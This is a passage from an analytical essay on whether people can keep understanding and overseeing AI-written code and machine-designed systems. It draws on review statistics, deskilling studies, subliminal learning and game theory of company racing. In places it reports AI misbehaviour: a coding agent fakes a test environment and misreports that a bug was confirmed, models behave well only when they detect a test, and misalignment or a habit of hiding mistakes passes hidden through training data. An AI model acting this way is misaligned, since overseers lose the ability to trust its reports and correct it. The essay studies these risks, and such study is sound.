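| Mass-submission accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The first row supports the view that people can keep up, because the share of ordinary pull requests that got a human review did not fall. The share was lower for AI-written pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. But that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, the rate in June 2026 was 78% for both groups. A small number of projects that merge a lot of code for their size probably account for the difference.

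Human review fell more steeply among mass-submission accounts, whose share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. But in projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. Much of the drop to 20% therefore comes from projects joining the sample during the study. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this code AI had written.

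Review comments per line of code fell almost everywhere. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of that for pull requests without detected AI and 36% for those with it. In the published counts, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. The rate therefore fell more because changes became longer than because reviewers commented less on each one. This is consistent with people keeping roughly the same habits while the volume of code grew.

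Comments are only a proxy for attention, because a reviewer can read every line closely and have nothing to add, and better code or better automatic checks would leave less to comment on. The line counts also include files that a program generated or that someone copied from another project, which reviewers often have good reason to skip. Still, Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release, so a decline in review activity is reasonable cause for concern.

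The study covers only open-source projects, and the most capable models come from companies that keep their code private. Those companies might review code more carefully than open-source projects do, because a fault in a large training run is expensive, or less carefully, because they are racing each other.

### Accounts from inside AI companies

Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company expects its staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it instead. Even full-time reviewers could struggle to keep up. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind at once. Anyone checking all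 the fixes properly would face much the same difficulty.

One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything works and they feel unnecessary, but on others everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another had not written any code for about five months.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team behind the product claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody keeps a complete mental model of any very large program, even one written entirely by people. In a well-run human project, though, someone knows each part. A team could lose that knowledge without noticing, since the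 program would go on working.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps. Bodkin and colleagues report that in July 2026 Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, where people mostly intervene when something looks wrong, and said the company was pushing toward step 4. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the work.

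Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who helped develop the company's methods for training models to reason in words, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers now have less of "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. That phrase covers both premise 2a and premise 2b. Selsam added that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and reported barely looking at raw code anymore.

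Selsam made this remark to support a different worry, that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and will behave well for the test. If that is right, the loss of ownership is more serious, because researchers who don't read the code have to rely on the models' accounts of it and would have little means of checking whether those accounts were true.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's most capable model, to read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

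These statements come from a handful of individuals rather than a survey. Selsam was arguing that people should be alarmed, and AI companies have some interest in making their models sound formidable. None of the statements includes the share of code that goes unread. Still, people at two competing companies describe the same change in their own working habits, which they are in a good position to know about.

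### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may also get worse at checking it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which automation researchers still cite. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator only has to step in when the machine fails. But the operator has had little practice and has not followed events closely enough to know what state the system is in. Better automation leaves the operator even less prepared for the remaining failures, because there are fewer chances to practice.

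*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a related effect. According to Anthropic, where the work was done, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the Python programming language at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they used Trio to build two features and then took a quiz on it. Half could consult an AI chat assistant during the task, while the other half had only web search and documentation.

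Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, gives the results:

- The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point scale.
- The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails.
- The median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without, a difference small enough to be chance.

Participants with AI scored 0.738 standard deviations lower on the quiz than those without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. But each group had only 26 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, or from a small effect to a very large one.

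The debugging result matters most for oversight, since a person who reviews AI-written code is largely looking for reasons it might fail. But the experiment measured what people failed to learn in a single session and did not track experts' skills over months. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert gets out of practice, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good. Shen and Tamkin's results are stronger evidence about novices than about someone like Selsam, who has worked on AI for more than 15 years.

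Participants who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves, showed a better grasp of the library. But they chose their own approach, so the more curious or more able participants may simply have asked more questions. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. The paper doesn't prove this, because the AI group was not slower and the quiz covered only one library.

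Nobody yet has good evidence on whether AI is eroding skills across the profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI, while their ability without it stays flat or declines. These experiments are too small to show that AI is eroding skills at scale. Companies' usage data cover far more people but don't measure what those people can do without AI.

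*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and reasoning. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and the person eventually approves requests without paying much attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

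Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if tired supervisors approve bad work, later training may reward it. The position paper reviews other people's studies, some on tasks quite unlike code review, such as essay writing. It makes a good case that a person's approval is weak evidence of understanding, but it does not measure how far oversight of AI research has declined.

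Mitchell and colleagues also think the decline is avoidable. They want agents to pause at important points so that the supervisor has to think. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work. These measures take time away from production, and a company that adopted AI to go faster may be reluctant to give up that time.

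### Managing large systems without reading them

Programmers have stopped reading a whole layer of their work before, and it worked well. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which specifies each small operation of the processor. Later ones wrote in higher-level languages and used a program called a compiler to produce the detailed instructions, which hardly anyone reads now. Chan and colleagues compare this to how AI might improve oversight, since higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. Perhaps people will similarly supervise AI research through plain-language descriptions.

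The comparison with compilers supports the idea that people can understand a system without reading all of it, but it is less helpful on whether they can trust an AI system's description. A compiler follows fixed rules, so apart from rare compiler bugs, the source code a programmer reads accurately describes what the program will do. An instruction in English leaves many choices to the agent, and the agent's summary may omit some of them or describe them wrongly.

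In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for a video, the agent produced one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Still suspicious, Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

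Luu was still happy with the result, because the next change the agent named was the right one and the exercise saved a lot of time. But Luu uncovered the fake only by knowing how to run the test without the agent. A supervisor who had lost that skill, or who had 50 more videos to watch that day, might well have accepted it.

Large organisations offer another precedent. The head of a big software project relies on reports from engineers who know their own parts, rather than reading every line of code. That works because someone understands each part and can answer questions about it. If AI agents write both the code and the reports, the project head may usually be just as well informed, but there may be no person to ask when the reports turn out to be wrong.

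Some developers accept that nobody will read everything and try to keep a person responsible. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani withdrew earlier advice to review every line of AI-written code. Osmani still thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it, but that agents can do much of the reading. A team at the software company StrongDM has dropped human review. As Simon Willison explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), people write specifications and test scenarios, and agents write and revise the code until it passes. People in such a team know what the software is for and how it behaves in the scenarios, but they have given up knowing how its parts work together.

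There is some evidence that this need not harm quality. *Writing code by hand is over, forever* (Capella Sánchez, 2026) reports that the software company Filestage went from about 200 merged pull requests a month to 300 with no rise in bug reports. But this is one company's experience, and the increase was half, not eightfold. Bug reports also count only the faults that somebody notices, and a subtle mistake in a model's training data might never be noticed.

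### Signs that people are keeping up

The figures that AI companies currently publish don't show whether people can keep up with the volume of AI-made work. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counted as a success if another Claude judged that Claude had clearly done the job without needing correction. Fewer corrections could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that staff no longer look closely enough to find them. Bodkin and colleagues similarly complain that none of the measures that both Anthropic and OpenAI publish shows whether staff understand what the agents produced.

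Chan and colleagues propose that companies record, for each past defect, how serious it was, what review the faulty change had received and how long the fault went unnoticed. If people are supervising larger systems through better tools, serious defects should not become more common per change or take longer to find as output grows. This test works only after the damage is done, so Chan and colleagues also suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the company's checks catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that such an exercise mainly tests automatic monitoring. To test people, a company could ask engineers to find, without AI, a fault in a system they are responsible for.

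The accuracy of summaries is easier to check, because an engineer could read the code for a random sample of changes in full and compare it with what the agent reported. Doing the same for sessions in which nobody corrected Claude would help explain Anthropic's falling correction rate. Few serious faults would probably mean that staff were stepping in less because Claude needed less help, while many would mean that people had stopped noticing the faults.

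## Whether machine-made designs can be understood at all

Extra reviewers and more reading time help only if the reviewers can understand the design. The stronger form of premise 2a holds that people would be unable to understand some machine-made designs however much time they had. One of the oldest well-documented candidates for such a design is an electronic circuit from the 1990s.

### Circuits that no engineer would draw

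Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit on a real chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The circuit had the simple task of telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The chip was a grid of small cells that a computer could rewire by changing the bits in a memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits set what those cells did and how they connected. A circuit with a clock could time the waves easily, but Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, and the waves lasted about 100,000 times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

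The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and repeated these steps:

1. It loads each string onto the chip and plays five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
2. It scores the circuit by how much its average output voltage differs between the two tones.
3. It keeps the best string and breeds 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, by mixing pairs of strings and flipping a few bits.

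None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about the 4,100th generation, the best circuit did it perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he froze them. Freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

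Engineers exclude such effects on purpose. Nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit while designing it, so a designer divides the circuit into parts, restricts how the parts can affect one another, and treats each part as a simple unit. These restrictions also allow other people to understand the result. Thompson's program selected circuits only by their scores, so it did not favour designs that kept to the restrictions.

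The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10°C it had been exposed to during evolution, but its output began to waver when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

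Later laboratory work explained a good deal of the design. The unconnected cells lay beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and they slightly changed the delays. Nobody found out how the circuit registered the length of a wave, and the effect did not appear in a simulation or in a copy built from separate chips. But even without explaining this central mechanism, engineers established that the circuit returned to a known state in every cycle of the input, so faults were unlikely to build up over months of use.

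AI now designs hardware that looks just as strange. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, and colleagues described wireless chips whose metal parts resemble random patterns of pixels. They trained a neural network to predict how any such pattern would handle radio signals, then searched for patterns with the properties they wanted. Sengupta said people could not really understand the shapes, though the shapes could outperform conventional designs.

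Engineers have good behavioural understanding of the chip, because the physics of radio waves in metal is well known. They can calculate what a given pattern will do and then measure the finished chip. But they have little design understanding, because nobody can give a reason for each pixel as a human designer could for each part. There may be no such reason if the pattern works only as a whole.

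### Readable and unreadable learning rules

A learning algorithm is harder to check than a chip, because its effects show up only in the systems it trains. Two searches for better learning algorithms, both by researchers at Google, produced very different results.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a better optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in each weight. Each candidate was a short program made from 45 common mathematical functions. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, a standard human-designed optimiser. In each round, it drew two candidates at random, copied the better one, changed a single statement in the copy, and discarded the oldest candidate. One search generated between 200,000 and 300,000 programs.

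The raw programs were messy. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements had no effect on the output, and software could remove them automatically. The researchers then deleted statements that made almost no difference and tidied up the rest by hand. In one place, the program squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding out whether it is positive or negative. The finished optimiser, called Lion, fits on three lines:

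c = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

new *w* = *w* − η × (sign(c) + λ*w*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *w* is a weight, *g* is the current slope of the loss, *m* is a running average of past slopes, η is the step size and λ is a constant that pulls weights towards zero. The sign of c is +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves the same distance and the data determine only the direction. Anyone can work through a case by hand. For example, if *m* is −0.1 and *g* is 2, then c is 0.11, and the weight goes down by η.

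This readable rule cut the computing needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google uses it in its search advertising system. On some large language tasks, it was no better than AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, praises Lion for being compact and easy to analyse, but warns that rules discovered on small tasks may not carry over to large ones. Reading Lion's three lines does not show whether it will carry over, or fully explain why it works. The researchers' intuition, for which they offered some experimental support, is that using only the sign adds a kind of noise that helps a network cope with new examples.

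The second search was for a rule of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the result, which they also published in *Nature*. Their rule is itself a neural network. Gaspard (2026) explains in *GREMLIN* that it works like a teacher. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets, and the training program moves the agent's outputs towards them.

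The teacher's weights were random at first, so its output was useless. The researchers had many agents learn from it in different games and measured how well they did. They then calculated how to change the teacher's weights so that the agents would score higher, and repeated the process. The resulting rule matched or beat the best existing ones on several demanding benchmarks, including some with games not used in the search.

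The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. When the researchers analyzed these predictions after the search, they found that some carried information about what was about to happen, such as large rewards or how undecided the agent would be. This is progress in understanding the rule, but it only identifies things the rule responds to and is not a complete description like Lion's three lines.

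Outsiders can still test a rule they cannot read and find out where it succeeds. Gaspard, an independent researcher, used the published version to train small agents on six games designed by people. The rule did better than DQN, a well-known rule written by hand, on two of them. The agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and had less experience, so the result is weak evidence about the rule at full scale.

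Lion is readable largely because its makers decided before the search began to allow only programs made of ordinary mathematical steps. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, allowed any setting of a network's weights, and Thompson allowed any setting of the chip's bits. People who set up such a search can choose the form of the answer. *OPTScientist* (2026) looks for optimisers in a restricted programming language where every quantity has a declared type, partly because unrestricted searches through code tend to produce programs that are hard to audit.

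That choice can reduce performance. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding learning rules. Short formulas worked poorly when a rule had many inputs or had to remember earlier steps. Language models that wrote candidate rules as code found good ones after few trials, provided they started from a good existing algorithm. A company that insisted on a readable rule would therefore lose little performance in some cases but quite a lot in others.

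Researchers can sometimes search for a design in a form people can't read, then translate the result into one they can. Goldie and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers studied a learned rule and then replaced it with a formula they wrote by hand. But a translation may leave out whatever made the original work in unusual cases, so people have to test it as a new rule.

A readable learning rule also doesn't make the trained network readable, since the weights of a network trained with Lion are as hard to interpret as any others. Restricting the search preserves design understanding but doesn't improve mechanistic understanding.

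### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader can also miss what matters in training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that show no sign of the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
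2. A filter throws away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to about 60%. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open model and 10,000 lists of numbers. In the most favourable setting with the model's usual instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

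*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two other teams who found that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour that nobody wanted, can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. If the student starts with the same weights the teacher had before acquiring the trait, training it to copy the teacher's answers moves its weights in broadly the same direction as the teacher's moved, even if the answers have nothing to do with the trait.

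A model with two weights is enough to show the idea. It multiplies each weight by its own input and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, so every answer is 0. Suppose the question about animals has the inputs 2 and 1, and training on it moves the teacher's weights to 2 and 1. The teacher's answer is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

An unrelated question has the inputs 1 and 1, and the teacher's answer to it has changed from 0 to 3. The student, whose weights are still 0 and 0, trains only on that answer. Because the two inputs are equal, training moves both weights by the same amount, say to 1 and 1. The student's answer to the animal question is now 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is more than half of the way from 0 to the teacher's 5, although the student never trained on that question.

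For a real network, small steps and a loss that measures squared error, the same reasoning gives approximately

student's move · teacher's move = η × (sum of the squared changes in the teacher's answers)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching entries of the two moves and adding up the results. A positive total means the moves point in the same general direction. Squares are never negative, so training cannot push the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the teacher's answers to the training questions at all. In the example, the step size is 1/3 and both sides equal 3. If the student had started from different weights, the gap between its answers and the teacher's would come largely from the different starting points, and the guarantee would not hold.

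Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested pairs of small Pythia language models. They compared each student with control students whose number lists came from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and how large the gain was in those runs.

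| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the words alone. With this method, students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so starting the student from different weights than the teacher may offer less protection in practice than the number experiments suggest.

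Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common shortcut called LoRA, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. Without them, the figure for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The two results are compatible if the strength of the effect varies greatly with the setup, but then developers cannot yet predict when a trait will pass.

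Researchers have begun to locate the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared as often as the originals but in no meaningful order. In Pythia models, this kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, so much of the hidden signal was how often each number occurred. A program can count these frequencies, though a person reading the lists would notice nothing. In another family of models, the same replacement kept only 5% to 36% of the effect.

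This matters when models help train their successors. Suppose a model with a slight tendency to hide its mistakes writes practice problems for a successor built from the same starting weights. A reviewer could read every problem, find each one correct and well written, and approve the data, but the successor might still pick up the tendency. More time would not help, because the reviewer would not think to look for the relevant pattern.

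Developers can respond by recording which model produced each set of data, so that they know which models to test. But testing the teacher may not be enough. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had worded the preference. They concluded that people need to examine the teacher's own training data too. If that teacher also learned from an earlier model, the search has to go back another generation. Most of the detailed evidence so far concerns small models and preferences for animals, so it shows that models can pass on preferences this way, but not how much dangerous behaviour they pass on.

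### Not yet understood, or beyond understanding

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in June 2026 that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), a commentary on their editorial, explains their argument that human understanding may not keep up with AI's rapid development. Without a sustained effort, people may come to depend on systems they neither understand well nor govern effectively.

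Horvitz and West's argument is about speed and effort, since they would have little reason to call for more work on keeping AI intelligible if they thought it impossible. Like Wiener's warning, theirs supports the weaker form of premise 2a, in which understanding comes too late, and is a reason to invest in understanding now.

One experiment tested whether people can learn ideas from a machine far better than they are at chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then turned these "concepts" into chess puzzles.

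Four of the world's strongest grandmasters first tried a set of chess puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
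| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop that it planned to withdraw a move later, whereas a grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the program's calculations, the grandmaster understood the reason for the extra step and explained that it provoked a pawn to advance, which ruled out a useful plan for Black and gave White a target for an attack.

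Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each test, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 afterwards. Much of the improvement came from the first player. The other three went from 13 to 19 out of 40, a rise small enough to be chance. No comparison group of grandmasters took both tests without the lessons, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the players had learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one, which counted as wrong.

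Schut and colleagues also chose concepts that looked teachable. Their study is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, but it cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they can learn. The pupils were among the few people best equipped to learn it, and chess has fixed rules and clear results, which someone studying a machine-designed training method would not have.

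Even so, the experiment undermines the inference that people could not understand these ideas because they had not found them in centuries of chess. A failure to understand something so far is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, accepts that people hardly understand how today's AI works, but expects physics and neuroscience to help build a science that explains it. This research programme is a sensible response to such ignorance, though nobody can promise that it will succeed.

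Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the stronger claim. In "Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence" (2019), he argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A completely accurate account of a decision that depends on billions of weights would have to include them all, which is too many for anyone to take in. A shorter account would be less accurate because it would leave something out.

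A counting argument supports part of this. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ shorter strings that could describe them, so some have no shorter exact description. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If a design is like a string that can't be shortened, nobody can summarise it without losing detail.

But trained networks are far from random strings, since engineers can often shrink them considerably without much loss. More importantly, people seldom need an exact description of the whole. The order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has no short summary, yet anyone can check that the pack contains four aces. Nobody understands a car engine by the standard of complete accuracy, because no explanation of it covers every atom. Yampolskiy's argument rules out a kind of understanding that engineers have always managed without. People may still be able to answer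 the particular questions they care about, such as whether a system will deceive its users. Some of those questions may have no general method of solution, but showing that requires a separate proof.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can hold only a few things in mind at once and that some ideas are too hard for most of them, so a much more intelligent system would presumably have ideas that are too hard for everyone. This is plausible, but people deal with the limits of a single mind by writing things down, using computers and dividing up the work, as engineers on any large software project do.

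That method does not work well on Thompson's circuit. The circuit's parts affected one another in ways that its wiring diagram did not include, so people could not study them separately and combine the results. Yampolskiy's conclusion is most convincing for designs like this, where the explanation cannot be divided into pieces small enough for one person to understand. The searches for learning rules suggest that developers can partly avoid such designs if they are willing to restrict the form of the answer and accept any resulting loss in performance.

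If a design is too large to explain in full, people would have to rely on a simplified account and check whether the omitted details matter. One test, suggested by the chess study, is whether people who have learned the explanation can predict what the system will do in new cases. By that measure, the grandmasters learned something, but after their lessons they still missed AlphaZero's move in 28 of the 52 puzzles.

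## Whether people would have reason to understand

Premise 2b is that people will lack the incentive to understand machine-made systems, including those they could understand if they tried. For example, an engineer whose AI agent has delivered a working program may gain very little by finding out how the program works. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, had a good reason to, because understanding the moves could help them win games.

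### Who gains from reading

The engineer, the company and the public each have a different stake in whether somebody reads a change. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to understand a change, and one change in 200 contains a serious fault that a careful reader would catch. A missed fault costs the engineer 20 hours of repairs. It costs the company as a whole the equivalent of 400 hours, and society as a whole 2,000, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. Dividing each cost by 200 gives the average benefit of reading one change:

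- 6 minutes for the engineer
- 2 hours for the company
- 10 hours for society

An engineer would skip reading the AI's changes if the tests had passed and the engineer's manager counted finished work. The company would want the changes read, unless a rival was about to release something and an hour's delay would cost far more than an hour's wages.

If designs became harder to follow, so that understanding a change took five hours, the company would stop reading too, because its benefit would still be only two hours. The benefit to society would be ten hours, twice the time spent reading. Premises 2a and 2b are logically independent, but in practice difficulty weakens the motive to understand designs long before it makes understanding them impossible.

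A company can bring its engineers' interests closer to its own by holding them accountable for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and deferred less to automation. Current practice makes little use of accountability. The definition of Claude "leading" a task at Anthropic requires a person to approve the result, but not to understand it. Since approval is enough to finish the job, it is unsurprising that some staff no longer read the code.

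### A game between two companies

A company that wants to review its AI-made designs may hesitate if its rival skips review. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to review thoroughly or to skip the review and release sooner. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by skipping whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B reviews and 1 instead of 0 if B skips. The same holds for B, so both skip and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both reviewed.

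Now suppose a court or regulator imposes a charge of 2 on any company that skips review. If B reviews, A gets 3 by reviewing and 4 − 2 = 2 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by reviewing and 1 − 2 = −1 by skipping. Reviewing is now the best choice for each company whatever the other does, so both review and get 3, and neither pays the charge.

In this game, a company always gains exactly 1 by skipping a review, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter it if the penalty is certain. If the company might not be caught, the penalty times the chance of being caught has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 then works only if the authorities catch more than half of all skipped reviews. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be above 10.

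The charge also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A reviews and B skips the review, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. A law that binds only one developer could leave the company that reviews with nothing.

The payoffs are assumptions, and people who reject premise 2b would dispute them. If a company that skips review while its rival does not loses more than 1 from the resulting faults, it has reason to review even without a law. But such losses may come late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, but a company that has taken risks may lose everything it earned at the end of the race. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company can be ahead for a long time before it finds out whether the risks were worth taking.

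### Trust and transparency between rivals

Real companies face the choice again with each new model, which gives them a way to hold each other to reviewing. Suppose each company reviews until it discovers that the other has skipped, and then skips for good. A cheat gains 1 in every round before discovery and loses 2 in every round afterwards. If a company values each round at δ times the one before, and discovery takes *k* rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as

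δᵏ ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.7, the threat deters cheating if it is discovered after three rounds (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) but not after four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

OpenAI has written something like this threat into its policy. The 2025 version of its safety framework stated that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards," a line that critics objected to (Fortune, 2025). The critics had reason to worry, since one careless release could lead to others. But in a repeated game, the prospect of such a response also deters the first careless release, provided that rivals can see one another's safeguards.

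*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by economists at MIT and Columbia, examines how much seeing a rival's behaviour matters. In their model, two companies develop AI at a steady speed until they stop for good. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company carries on, whatever its rival does, as long as another month of work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster that month. Once the chance of disaster exceeds that percentage, each company would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

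If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger of continuing exceeds the gain. A company can risk stopping first because its rival will notice and follow. If the rival is slow to find out, the company that stopped falls behind while it waits and could still suffer a disaster caused by its rival. If the delay is long enough, each company's racing can give the other reason to keep racing forever, and disaster becomes certain.

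Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can't be sure its rival is rational, because some companies might never stop under any circumstances. In one of their numerical examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the model's unit of time is a year, their formulas give these results:

| Average delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What rational companies do |
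|---|---|
| 3 years | Either stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | Race forever |
| 6 months | Gain by stopping first |

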